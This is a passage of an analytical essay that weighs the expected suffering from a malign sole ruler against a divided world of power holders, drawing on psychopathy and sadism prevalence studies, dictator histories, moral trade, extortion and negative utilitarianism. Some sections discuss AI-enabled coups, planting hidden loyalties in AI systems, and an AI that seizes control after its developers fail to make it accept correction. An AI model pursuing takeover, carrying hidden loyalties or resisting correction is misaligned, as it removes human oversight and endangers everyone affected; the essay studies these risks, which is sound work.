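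Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on where the line is drawn. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples of adults who were neither prisoners nor patients. The strictest instrument in these studies was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which an assessor scores 20 items after interviewing the person and searching their records. A score of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires.

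| Group | Measure | Share counted as psychopaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples (11,497 people) | Various | 4.5% (1.6–7.9%) |
| Samples assessed with the PCL-R or its short version | Interview-based rating | 1.2% (0–3.7%) |
| Samples assessed in other ways | Mostly self-report | 5.4% (1.9–9.5%) |
| Community samples | Various | 1.9% (0–5%) |
| University students | Various | 8.1% (5.7–10.6%) |
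| People in certain organisations (668 people) | Various | 12.9% (3.2–24.7%) |

The last row is weak evidence that psychopaths rise to the top, because it comes from only three studies. One covered American managers and executives, another Australian purchasing professionals, and the third an Australian advertising agency where nearly half the participants were low-level employees. The two Australian studies also set their cut-offs relative to the test's average, one at 1.5 standard deviations above it and the other at 2. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of ordinary people would pass the lower cut-off and 2 per cent the higher one, whatever their absolute level of psychopathy. The difference between organisations and other groups persisted when the researchers adjusted for the type of test, but 16 samples are too few for a reliable adjustment.

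Estimates of narcissism vary just as much. Gawda (2026), in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, cites rates of 6.2 per cent and 1 per cent from the same American survey of 34,653 people. The lower figure counts a symptom only if it caused distress or impairment. It therefore excludes contented narcissists with successful careers, who are more likely to win power. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* cites estimates that 2 to 5 per cent of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. About 7 per cent of students sampled report a milder "everyday sadism", which might draw people to violent films and brutal sports. Machiavellianism has no diagnostic threshold, so it has no comparable figure.

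None of these percentages is an estimate of p. The PCL-R gives points for juvenile delinquency and for breaking parole, which reveal little about what someone would do with control of a galaxy. A psychopath may exploit people without caring whether they suffer, and lose interest in them once there is nothing left to gain. Someone who enjoys a bloody boxing match may be horrified by torture. According to the review *Psychopathy and Sadism*, coldness, lack of remorse and grandiosity predict sadism better than other psychopathic traits, so a cold, grandiose person is more worrying than an impulsive one with the same total score.

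### How many people want others to suffer

Surveys that ask people directly whether they want others to suffer come closer to measuring p. In a data set of more than 37,000 people that Moshagen and colleagues published in 2024, nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Many of them may have been thinking of one hated person, and the suffering they had in mind may have been mild or brief.

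*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses "fanatics" to mean people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. The essay presents a survey of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment. Participants rated their agreement with the claim that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted only those who agreed, also chose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this.

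Between 11 and 14 per cent of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. In the first three countries, 7 to 11 per cent said they would create such a system themselves if they could, compared with 16 to 23 per cent in the other three. Support for creating hell correlated weakly with sadism (0.25) and somewhat more strongly with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

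Taken literally, these answers would put p above 10 per cent, but there are good reasons not to take them literally. The researchers recruited 3,082 people and excluded about two-thirds who didn't meet their criteria. That left an average of about 180 per country, so chance alone could move a national figure by around 5 percentage points. The samples came from online panels and did not represent their countries, some meanings may have shifted in translation, and paid participants have a reason to click quickly. Most importantly, people can agree with a statement about hell without wanting one nearly enough to order an AI to build it and keep it running for centuries.

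Nobody has measured how many of these people would act on their answers. If between one in a hundred and one in ten would, those who would act make up roughly 0.1 to 2.5 per cent of the population. Some sadists have no interest in punishing the wicked, so p should be slightly higher, perhaps 0.2 to 3 per cent. This range is a guess, and most of the uncertainty is about how many people who endorse cruelty would carry it out.

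The essay's estimate that 6 to 12 per cent of people are fanatics is less useful here. It relies on surveys of support for ideological violence, such as the death penalty for leaving a religion, and many people who want their enemies dead do not want them tortured. The essay also calls the estimate a rough approximation.

### What history's dictators show

Althaus and Baumann give reasons besides a craving for power why malevolent people might be more likely than others to reach the top. Where politics is lawless, anyone reluctant to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage. Clever malevolent people also hide their malevolence. Those with good self-control rarely end up in prison or therapy, where researchers find most of their subjects, and many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill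 noted Chamberlain's mistake but said he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann caution that such statements may have been diplomacy.

Althaus and Baumann's main evidence is a list of dictators. They see clear signs of malevolence in ten rulers, including Stalin, Hitler, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, and say there were many others. Stalin, for example, had former comrades killed, gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who governed fairly well, such as Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Marcus Aurelius.

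They themselves raise the objection that historians and journalists, with hindsight, may notice signs of cruelty in leaders who killed millions and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Nobody can now test Stalin's personality, so any diagnosis relies on the memories of people who feared, hated or flattered him. Power may also have changed these rulers, in which case their cruelty in office is weak evidence of what kind of person wins office. That explanation fits sadism better than fanaticism, since Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and Lenin was already calling for a war of extermination in 1906.

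A more serious problem is that a list of the worst dictators does not show what share of dictators were malevolent. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* counts 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Eight of the ten named dictators held power in that period, which is 0.7 per cent of all leaders. If half the leaders were autocrats, the share is 1.4 per cent of autocrats, and if the list also leaves out four malevolent autocrats for every one it names, the share rises to about 7 per cent. Both assumptions are guesses, and some of these rulers may have been malevolent without wanting suffering for its own sake. But this rough estimate suggests most autocrats, even bad ones, were not like Stalin.

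Politicians in democracies may also differ from the public. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a six-item questionnaire on the dark factor. On a scale from 1 to 5, the candidates averaged about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in another study. That is a large difference, but the two groups differed in age and answered in different settings, and the comparison doesn't cover the extreme scores that matter most.

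Ideology may explain atrocities as much as personality does. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 at least partly to ideology, all but the First World War and Leopold's Congo. Althaus and Baumann agree that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than the personalities of individual leaders. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, so the leader's character matters too. A reader commenting on the essay argues that mass violence can also come from mainstream worldviews that seem rational and benevolent, citing the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. If so, screening out obvious fanatics and sadists would miss some dangerous rulers.

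### How much one leader can change

If institutions and circumstances determined what governments do, a ruler's character would hardly matter. This is hard to test because events also affect who rules. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions, so a link between leaders and growth may mean that leaders affect growth or that growth affects who leads.

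*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studies leaders who died in office, 65 from natural causes and 12 in accidents. The date of a heart attack or a plane crash should have nothing to do with the state of the economy, so if growth shifts unusually sharply after such deaths, the change of leader is probably the cause. Growth did shift, most strongly in autocracies where the leader faced few constraints. *Leader Value Added* translates this result into a standard deviation across leaders of about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth. Over ten years, a leader one standard deviation better than average would leave the economy about 16 per cent larger than an average leader would.

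The evidence for a contrast between autocracies and democracies is weaker. The democratic part of the sample contained only 22 leaders, so the study could easily have missed a real effect there. Easterly and Pennings (2025) estimated each leader's contribution separately, relative to other leaders of the same country. They found few statistically significant contributions, and leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely to have one. *Shrinking dictators* likewise reports at least as much variation between leaders in democracies as in autocracies. Growth varies more from year to year in autocracies for reasons other than leadership, which can make dictators look more influential than they are.

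These studies are weak evidence about q. They compare leaders brought to power by the same system, so if a system always selected cruel people, one cruel leader would replace another and the studies would show no change. They also measure economic growth, which depends on the work of millions of people and on world markets, while a ruler has much more direct control over whether prisoners are tortured. Every leader in the data faced limits that a sole ruler with obedient machines would escape, so even if the sceptics are right about dictators and growth, that ruler's character would probably matter far more than any past leader's.

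### Routes to sole power

How a ruler wins control affects who competes and who can stop them, and violent takeovers probably favour malign candidates most. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most fanatics who came to power, including Lenin, Mao and the leaders of Iran's revolution, did so through violent coups or revolutions. Hitler tried a coup, then won office legally and destroyed German democracy from within. Fanatics are certain of their cause, may be willing to die for it, and use terror more readily than their opponents. The same qualities would be an advantage in a civil war over advanced AI.

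An AI-enabled coup might involve little bloodshed, because machines could manipulate people or control key systems. According to the essay, this would widen the pool of possible plotters. Ambitious people who would never start a war might accept a bloodless coup, especially if they had persuaded themselves it was necessary. The average plotter would then be less cruel than the average revolutionary, and a would be lower.

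But AI also removes a safeguard, which is the need for human accomplices. Tom Davidson's work on AI-enabled coups, which he discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, is about seizures of power by tiny groups. A general who plans an ordinary coup needs many officers and thousands of soldiers, and a known sadist may struggle to win their trust. Someone whose only accomplices are machines doesn't need anyone's trust, so a sole ruler would be more likely to be malign. It is hard to tell whether this effect or the wider pool of plotters matters more.

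The likelihood that a sole ruler is malign also depends on the position from which they seize power. A head of government has already faced voters and journalists, and can use legal authority to give orders to AI systems in the army and the police. The leader of an AI company has faced a board and investors but no electorate, and might be able to plant hidden loyalties in systems that the government later relies on. Officers already command force, though an army coup is the route most likely to turn violent. In all three cases, a person's decision to seize sole power is some evidence about their character, because people who respect others' rights are less likely to try. But someone may want to rule without wanting anyone to suffer. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls such people "pure conquerors" and doubts that they would have any reason to inflict extreme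 suffering forever.

An elected world body would probably be the safest starting point. It would not amount to sole control in the narrow sense unless one person or faction captured it, and voters could examine the candidates first. No accurate test for malign candidates exists, but one would help. If 1 per cent of candidates were malign, and a test rejected 80 per cent of them and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the others, only about 0.2 per cent of those who passed would be malign. Most current measures are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever liar can pass them. Althaus and Baumann therefore call for measures that nobody can manipulate, and suggest ratings by past associates as one possibility. Even an excellent test would not stop someone who takes power without being tested. Elections are also less reliable at excluding vengeful candidates than sadists, because promising to punish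 traitors or heretics without mercy can win votes.

### If an AI takes control

The sole ruler might also be an AI that acts on its own goals. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that such an AI would be less bad than a human usurper. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for behaving well and can watch an AI far more closely than a society can watch a child. Davidson thought that the AI models of early 2025 already met human moral standards better than most humans do.

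But an AI that has seized the world is not typical, because its developers failed to control it. Davidson replies that this failure is stronger evidence about the AI's obedience than about its values. Training can fail to make an AI accept correction and still succeed in making it care about people. A human usurper, by contrast, is more likely than other humans to have dark traits. Humans are also more prone than AIs to sadism and revenge, and Davidson thinks they are more likely to make disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats.

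Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Developers may increasingly train AI systems by rewarding them for finishing tasks in automated environments, which might lead the systems to value efficiency and progress more than kindness. We also know far less about the range of possible AI values than about the range of human ones. Most people want love, friendship and games, and even a usurper would probably keep some of that. If AI values vary more widely, those of the AIs that seize power could be much worse than average. One commenter on Forethought's essay had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies s-risks. The commenter recalled that people there had often discussed the question and that several had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

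These objections matter less than they seem to for someone focused on suffering. An AI that filled the universe with efficient but joyless factories would waste nearly everything most people value, but it would be indifferent rather than malign. Its digital workers might still suffer. For an AI to be malign in the narrower sense would take a rarer accident, such as training that rewards spite or a near miss that reverses a humane goal. A guess of 0.1 to 5 per cent seems fair, though there is very little evidence for either bound. An AI that faithfully serves a malign human belongs with the human routes, since the human's wishes decide what happens.

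### Estimates of q and m

The next table combines the guessed range for p with guesses about how much each route favours malign people. An advantage below 1 means that malign candidates are less likely than other candidates to win by that route.

| Route to sole power | Advantage of malign candidates (a) | q if p is 0.2% | q if p is 1% | q if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of an elected body whose members voters have vetted | 0.5–1 | 0.1–0.2% | 0.5–1% | 1.5–3% |
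| Quiet AI-enabled coup by a political or company leader | 2–5 | 0.4–1% | 2–5% | 6–13% |
| Army coup, revolution or war | 5–20 | 1–4% | 5–17% | 13–38% |

Nobody has measured a for any of these routes. The ranges reflect only a judgement that violence favours malign people more than intrigue does, and that public scrutiny helps to keep them out. For a human ruler who takes power without the world's consent, q might reasonably lie between 1 and 15 per cent, and my middle guess is about 4 per cent. Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent for a truly horrible ruler is similar, but it also rests on judgement, so it does not independently confirm this estimate.

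If everyone in a divided world received an equal share, the share held by malign actors, m, would equal p, which is 0.2 to 3 per cent. As a rough comparison with today's world, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts three authoritarian states that are clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 per cent of the world's population and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. That low share may not last, since fanatical regimes controlled most of Europe and much of Asia in the early 1940s. A reasonable guess for m in a peaceful divided world is 0.2 to 5 per cent, with a middle value of about 1 per cent.

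The middle guess for q is higher than the one for m, which favours dividing power in the baseline model. The gap is more reliable than either figure alone, because an error in p moves both in the same direction. If vengeful people were three times as common as these estimates assume, q and m would both roughly triple. If the ruler were vetted, however, the gap could disappear or reverse.

Unequal wealth does not raise m by itself. If kind and cruel people are equally likely to become rich, the average malign share stays the same, but the actual share is harder to predict because it depends more on the character of a few owners. But if malign people pursue wealth and power harder than others, inequality gives them more to win. For example, if 1 per cent of holders are malign and each owns three times as much as the average other holder, m is about 3 per cent. Malign people may also keep more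 of what they win, because a fanatic with plans for the whole universe has more reason to save and expand than someone who wants a comfortable life.

Ruthless competition could matter more, because small differences in growth compound. If malign holders start with 1 per cent of resources and their holdings grow 1 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, they will own half of all resources after about 460 years. If their holdings shrink at the same rate, they will have about 0.01 per cent by then. Their holdings could shrink because fanatics reject inconvenient evidence, quarrel with possible allies and drive talented people away, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish scientists. They could also grow, because fanatics spend more on weapons, make more believable threats and might exploit digital workers in ways that others would refuse to.

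Which of these tendencies is stronger depends on how the holders compete. Trade and research under enforceable laws reward honesty and cooperation, so m should stay close to p or fall below it. Cruelty and deceit are more useful where holders can take one another's territory by force, and m could plausibly reach 10 to 30 per cent there, though that too is a guess.

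## How much harm a malign minority can do with its share

Malign actors who held 1 per cent of a divided world's resources might cause more or less than 1 per cent of the suffering that a malign ruler of everything would cause. Neighbours could pay or pressure them to stop. But malign holders could use cruelty to extort resources from people who hate it, and competition could make ordinary holders callous. In the toy model, b_P is the suffering that malign holders cause per unit of resources in a divided world, and b_S is the suffering that a malign sole ruler causes per unit. Most of the examples so far assume that the two are equal.

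### How many victims a computer could hold

In an online discussion of digital minds, one writer argued that a future with advanced technology, loosely regulated computing power and many different kinds of owner would probably contain vast amounts of torture. The writer first suggested that a small local computer cluster could run 10^15 human-years of experience per second. If people have lived for 20 or 30 years on average, each second would contain hundreds of times as much experience as all of human history.

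The writer later withdrew this figure. A football field of solar panels could probably power at most about 10^-3 human-years per second, which is 18 orders of magnitude less. That is still about 32,000 minds living at normal speed, roughly what computers as energy-efficient as the human brain could run on that power. To reach the original figure, a torturer would have to capture about 2 per cent of the Sun's light, and others would notice.

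The correction means that nobody could run a hell of cosmic size in a basement, but a holder who owns stars could still run a very large one. It also suggests that the number of victims depends on energy. A holder with 1 per cent of the world's energy could torment about 1 per cent as many minds as a ruler with all of it, so a sensible starting assumption is that b_P equals b_S.

Another participant agreed that such a future would probably contain torture, but thought torture would be a small fraction of the expected suffering and doubted that it would make the future bad on balance, unless one weighs suffering extremely heavily. The participant may well be right about the fraction, since indifference may cause more suffering than malice. But a strongly downside-focused person could still judge the future bad because of the torture.

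### Paying the malign to stop

People who find something terrible can pay others not to do it. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it. Victoria could also pay people to stop eating meat.

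The same approach could work on some malign holders. Suppose one of them owns 100 units of resources and plans to spend 10 on torture, which this person values as much as 15 units spent on anything else. Giving up the plan frees the 10 units for other uses, so any payment above 5 leaves the holder better off. If a million neighbours would each give a thousandth of a unit to prevent the torture, they could raise 1,000 units, or 200 times the minimum payment. They would still have to stop one another from free-riding.

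The price is low because this holder's appetite for cruelty is limited. Suppose instead that the holder values every unit spent on torture as much as three units spent on anything else, however much torture there already is. Such a person would spend all 100 units on torture, and the minimum price of stopping them would be 200. Buying out all such people would take 2 per cent of the world if they owned 1 per cent of it, and 20 per cent if they owned 10 per cent. If other pleasures lose their appeal as the holder gets more of them and torture does not, the price would be higher, and there may be no price at which the holder would stop.

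Forethought similarly argues that two groups are unlikely to gain much from moral trade if each values every extra unit of resources as much as the last. They can still gain if a single "hybrid good" satisfies both.

Payment might therefore stop most malign holders without preventing much suffering. Suppose a million holders share the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars equally, so that each has 100,000, and that 10,000 of the holders are malign. If 9,900 of these would each be content with the victims that one star can support, they would use 9,900 stars for torture. The other 100, who want as many victims as they can get, would use 10 million. Paying everyone with a limited appetite to stop would prevent only about 0.1 per cent of the torture.

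It is hard to say how many malign holders would have unlimited appetites. A sadist who wants to watch the victims is limited by how much he can watch. But Forethought argues that extremely rich people would spend most of their resources on whichever of their wants are hardest to satisfy, and these wants need not be kind. By the same reasoning, someone with many ordinary wants and a faint but limitless wish to punish the wicked might spend nearly everything on punishment. The behaviour of today's billionaires is weak evidence against this. Forethought estimates that they give away only about 6 per cent of their income, though they have far more than they need for themselves. Great wealth may not lead people to pursue their most expansive cruel goals if it does not lead them to pursue their most expansive moral ones.

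A substitute could sometimes work better than money. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and winning is worth 100, each can expect 50. But some ecologists might be satisfied with lifelike robot animals that cannot suffer, and the welfarists could leave the ecologists' favourite species alone. This compromise might be worth 60 to each side. Similarly, a sadist who enjoys the spectacle of torture might accept convincing victims that feel nothing, though one who wants the victims to really suffer would not.

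Vengeful people and fanatics may be harder to satisfy than sadists because they see punishment as a duty. Tomasik notes that when people hold a value sacred, an offer of money can make them less willing to give it up. They are more open to trading it for something else they hold sacred, so a fanatic might spare heretics in return for protection for a holy place.

### Pretenders, cheats and neighbours

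Payment also gives people a reason to pretend to be cruel. Ord's example is someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat, hoping others will pay them to stop. If 1 holder in 100 is malign and another 5 in 100 pretend convincingly, buying everyone out costs six times as much. A pretender might have to torture a few victims to be believed.

Ord does not expect such incentives to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering payment if they strongly believed that doing so made things worse. That is reassuring if the buyers act together. But a lone buyer who rescues one set of victims may keep paying even when the practice does more harm than good, because other people will have to pay any pretenders this encourages.

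Buyers also need to know that the seller will keep the bargain. Ord suggests that each side could deposit money that it would lose by cheating, and Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make ironclad contracts possible. Distance could make enforcement much harder. Tomasik points out that a message takes about 110 million years to cross the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and that a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors sent to it. He thinks it would be easiest to settle terms before anyone leaves to colonize space, or to mix the factions so that each galaxy contains people able to enforce the deal on the others. Even then, the settlers' values might change over billions of years.

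Neighbours could also use pressure. Forethought's historical examples include the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the United States government, and the many countries that abolished the slave trade under British pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so pressure can eventually change beliefs as well as behaviour. But in both cases the pressure came from a much stronger power, and those under pressure depended on the outside world. A holder with obedient machines and a private supply of energy would have much less to fear from disapproval or a boycott.

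### Threats from people who are not malign

Paying someone to stop cruelty is a trade if the cruelty would have happened anyway, and extortion if they planned it only because others might pay to prevent it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes trades from threats by how the parties judge the result. Both sides of a trade can agree that the commitments behind it did not make the world worse. After a threat, at least one side thinks the world would have been better if nobody had made the threat, whether or not the victim gave in.

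Threats matter for this comparison because anyone might make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that groups could commit themselves, or even alter their own minds, to produce things that others consider bad unless those others hand over resources. A group could instead threaten to withhold something good, but Forethought finds this less worrying because a threat to cause harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources.

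Even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future if people carried them out. Forethought considers a case in which carrying out threats takes up 1 per cent of all resources. As with a malign share of 1 per cent in the baseline model, the loss is small if happiness and suffering count equally, but the future is worse than nothing if suffering counts 100 times as much.

DiGiovanni accepts that intelligent parties would have a reason to settle before anyone carries out a threat, since both sides would be better off, but points out that the causes of war between rational human opponents could also apply to advanced AI systems. Each side may misjudge how determined the other is, and each may gain by bluffing. A failed negotiation could then cause suffering even if neither side wanted anyone to suffer.

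People who care strongly about suffering are especially vulnerable to extortion. If they care about all victims, a threatener can hurt them by harming a victim anywhere, including one created for the purpose, whereas someone who cares only about their own territory can defend it. Those who would give up a lot to prevent a little suffering could also lose a great deal to a threat that takes few resources to carry out. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

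A sadist's threats are more credible than other people's because the sadist would enjoy carrying them out. An ordinary extortionist gains nothing from torturing the victims after the target refuses, and may drop the threat. A malign minority could therefore use threats to gain a larger share of resources, which would raise m as well as b_P.

### Can anyone make threats safe?

People could commit never to give in to threats, and threateners who believed them would have little to gain from making any. But if the threateners didn't believe them, or had already committed to carrying out their threats, the victims would suffer.

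*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops a different defence for AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf. Their owners give them an extra goal, such as preventing some harmless event, which the agents care about as much as preventing the real harm. A threatener can then get the same concessions by threatening the harmless event, and nobody suffers if bargaining fails. Unlike a refusal to negotiate, this does not leave the threatener worse off, so they have no reason to resist it. The defence works only if the threatener believes that the agent has the new goal.

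A surrogate goal could greatly reduce the suffering caused by extortionists who want only resources, though the agent would still hand over the resources. A surrogate goal would fail against sadists, who would have their own reason to prefer the original threat.

A law against extortion could protect both the victims and the people who would otherwise pay, but Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a law that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a law would be stable. Existing legal systems forbid threats of violence and many kinds of blackmail, but not every threat to do something another person considers terrible, partly because the line is hard to draw objectively. Suppose Alice says she will build a factory farm unless Bob pays her. If factory farming is legal, Alice can claim that she is offering to sell Bob a favour. To prove extortion, a court would have to find out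 whether she would have built the farm if Bob had not cared about animals.

A shared ban on extreme cruelty would simplify these cases for any victims it covered, because it would forbid the act the extortionist threatens.

### When competition rewards people who ignore suffering

Competition could add to suffering even without malice or threats. In one argument, two groups race to settle space. Both want to fill it with happy minds, but only one also cares about avoiding suffering. That group has to check whether its methods hurt anyone and give up some that do, while the other can use whatever works fastest. The group that ignores suffering is therefore likely to settle more of space, and its values will shape more of the future.

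The careful group could try to settle first and deal with suffering later. That works if the suffering comes only from what settlers build at the end of the expansion. But the careful group may need to run computations that could suffer while it expands, and it would have to prepare for dangerous conflicts before meeting its rivals. It could also join the faster group and urge it to be careful, though the faster group might push it out for slowing the project.

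Forethought notes that altruists could own a growing share of wealth, because they may save more to help people in the distant future while others spend more on themselves. But this advantage takes time to build up, and a race for space could end too soon. The person who proposed the racing argument is deeply uncertain how strong its effect would be.

Much depends on whether the power holders agree on borders before they set out. If two groups start from the same place and travel at the same speed, one that leaves a year late out of caution could find every galaxy already taken. If they have already divided the galaxies and can enforce the agreement, the cautious group loses almost nothing by waiting a year.

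In a divided world, people who care about unintended suffering can also pay others to reduce it. If digital workers use half of all resources, and comfortable workers cost 2 per cent more than miserable ones, making them all comfortable would take 1 per cent of all resources. A minority that owned 5 per cent and cared about the workers could pay for this, so companies that treated workers well would not fall behind. Under a callous dictator, there is no one else to trade with, as MacAskill points out in the discussion of *How to make the future better*. A commenter replied that a decentralised and competitive world might derail moral and philosophical progress more easily. If so, the minority willing to pay might never become large enough.

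A sole ruler would have no competitors and so could treat every worker well without falling behind, but only a ruler who cared about the workers would do so.

### Comparing b_P with b_S

A malign sole ruler would probably cause more deliberate suffering per unit of resources than a malign minority. Nobody would oppose the ruler, so the ruler would not need to spend anything on armies or secrecy. The ruler would also have everyone within reach and could seize an enemy to take revenge, whereas someone who held one small territory might be able only to torment copies of that enemy.

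On the other hand, a sole ruler would have nobody to threaten, except perhaps distant civilisations, and no rivals to frighten with cruelty, so they would torture only as much as they wanted to. If that amount were limited, b_S would be low, because satisfying one person's appetite would take only a small part of the world's resources. Many small holders with the same limited appetite could cause far more suffering in total. But as the example of the stars suggests, people with unlimited appetites probably account for most of the expected harm, even if they are rare. For them, b_P and b_S should differ mainly because neighbours resist.

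A reasonable guess is that b_P lies between a third of b_S and the whole of it. This covers only cruelty that malign holders want for its own sake. Let h be the suffering that the other holders cause through threats and neglect, minus the suffering that one would expect from a sole ruler's neglect. A divided world then has less expected suffering if:

m·b_P + h < q·b_S

The next table uses the previous section's middle guesses of 4 per cent for q and 1 per cent for m, and sets b_S to 1. Expected suffering under a sole ruler is therefore 0.04 in every row.

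| Conditions in the divided world | b_P | h | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restrains malign holders | 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Neighbours prevent half the harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| The same, but threats that people carry out use 1 per cent of resources | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| The same as the second row, but rivalry leads other holders to mistreat digital workers | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

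The last row assumes that a fifth of all resources goes to workers who suffer a fifth as much per unit of resources as torture victims do, and that a sole ruler would have treated them well. If a sole ruler were just as callous, h would be close to zero and divided power would again be better.

With these values of q and m, and h at zero, sole rule would be safer only if malign holders in a divided world caused more than four times as much suffering per unit of resources as a malign sole ruler. Resistance from neighbours makes that unlikely. But if neighbours prevented half of the deliberate cruelty, an h above 0.035 would make sole rule safer. Threats that took up just over 3.5 per cent of the world's resources could do that, even if nobody who made them wanted anyone to suffer.

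## How the exchange rate between suffering and happiness changes the answer

Someone who gives happiness no weight need only compare expected suffering. Most people give it some weight, and they might accept slightly more suffering in return for a much happier world. How much more depends on k, their exchange rate. In the baseline model, k makes the difference between the two orders larger without changing which is better. But k can determine which is better when one order would produce more happiness and the other less suffering.

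### What the rate compares

Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), sees only two ways to put them on one scale. One is to measure both by their moral importance, but then a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so k must be 1. The other is to measure both by how much they raise or lower a person's wellbeing, but then a high k means rejecting some trades that make everyone better off. If everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, someone with a k of 10 would have to call the trade wrong.

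This objection is strongest when the person who suffers also gets the happiness. The victims of a malign minority get none of the happiness that other people enjoy. One can therefore consistently let people trade suffering for happiness in their own lives and still require a great deal of happiness for others before accepting one person's agony.

We can also replace the abstract question by asking how many stars devoted to the happiest possible lives it would take to outweigh one star devoted to torment. In the model, that number is kb/g, or k when g and b are both 1. People can answer this question without a common unit of feeling, but they may give a high number either because they think suffering matters more than equally intense happiness or because they think a star can power more intense suffering than happiness.

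Nobody is in a good position to estimate k for the most extreme states of mind. As Gloor notes in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an advanced civilisation might create states far better and far worse than human biology allows, and presumably nobody alive has felt either extreme. Within human limits, many people find suffering much stronger than happiness. Evolution may explain this, since an animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would neglect everything else, while few animals would choose unlimited pain. If that is the whole explanation, technology could close the gap, and k for the most extreme states might be close to 1. But some people think that creating happiness, however intense, will never be as urgent as relieving agony, and their k would stay high.

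### Four forms of negative utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight than happiness, and Ord distinguishes four forms of their view:

| Form | How it weighs happiness against suffering | Exchange rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Happiness has no weight |
| Lexical | Both count, but no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering | Happiness only breaks ties |
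| Lexical threshold | Some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh | Finite for lesser suffering, unlimited beyond the threshold |
| Weak | Suffering counts for more, but enough happiness outweighs it | A finite number above 1 |

Ord rejects all four views. He imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian wouldn't care whether this happened. A lexical one would care, but would still cause the loss to spare one inhabitant a pricked thumb.

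The lexical threshold view avoids both results, but Ord argues against it using a series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness should be able to outweigh agony. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the threshold has to say either that some tiny increase in pain makes things infinitely worse, or that at some point no further amount of happiness can improve the world even slightly.

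*Against Negative Utilitarianism* quotes Simon Knutsson's answer, that each additional amount of happiness may add less value than the last. If the total value of happiness can never exceed some ceiling, enough agony can outweigh any amount of happiness without a sudden jump in how bad pain is. Ord finds such a ceiling very unintuitive, though it seems less strange for a civilisation that already has trillions of happy people than for one with a few thousand.

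Some classical utilitarians focus on suffering because it is often easier to relieve than happiness is to create, and Ord does not object to this. In theory they still weigh suffering and happiness equally (k = 1), so in the model they would make the same choice between sole and divided power as other classical utilitarians.

### What rates people report

Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, separates what people value from what they expect. A person's normative ratio, or *N-ratio*, is their exchange rate between suffering and happiness. Their expected ratio, or *E-ratio*, is their forecast of how much good the future will contain relative to bad, so someone with an E-ratio of 1000:1 expects a thousand times as much good as bad. (The essay's summary reverses both ratios, giving N as goods-to-bads and E as bads-to-goods, but the main text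 and its examples are consistent.) Two people can therefore disagree about whether the future is worth having because one cares more about suffering or because one is more pessimistic.

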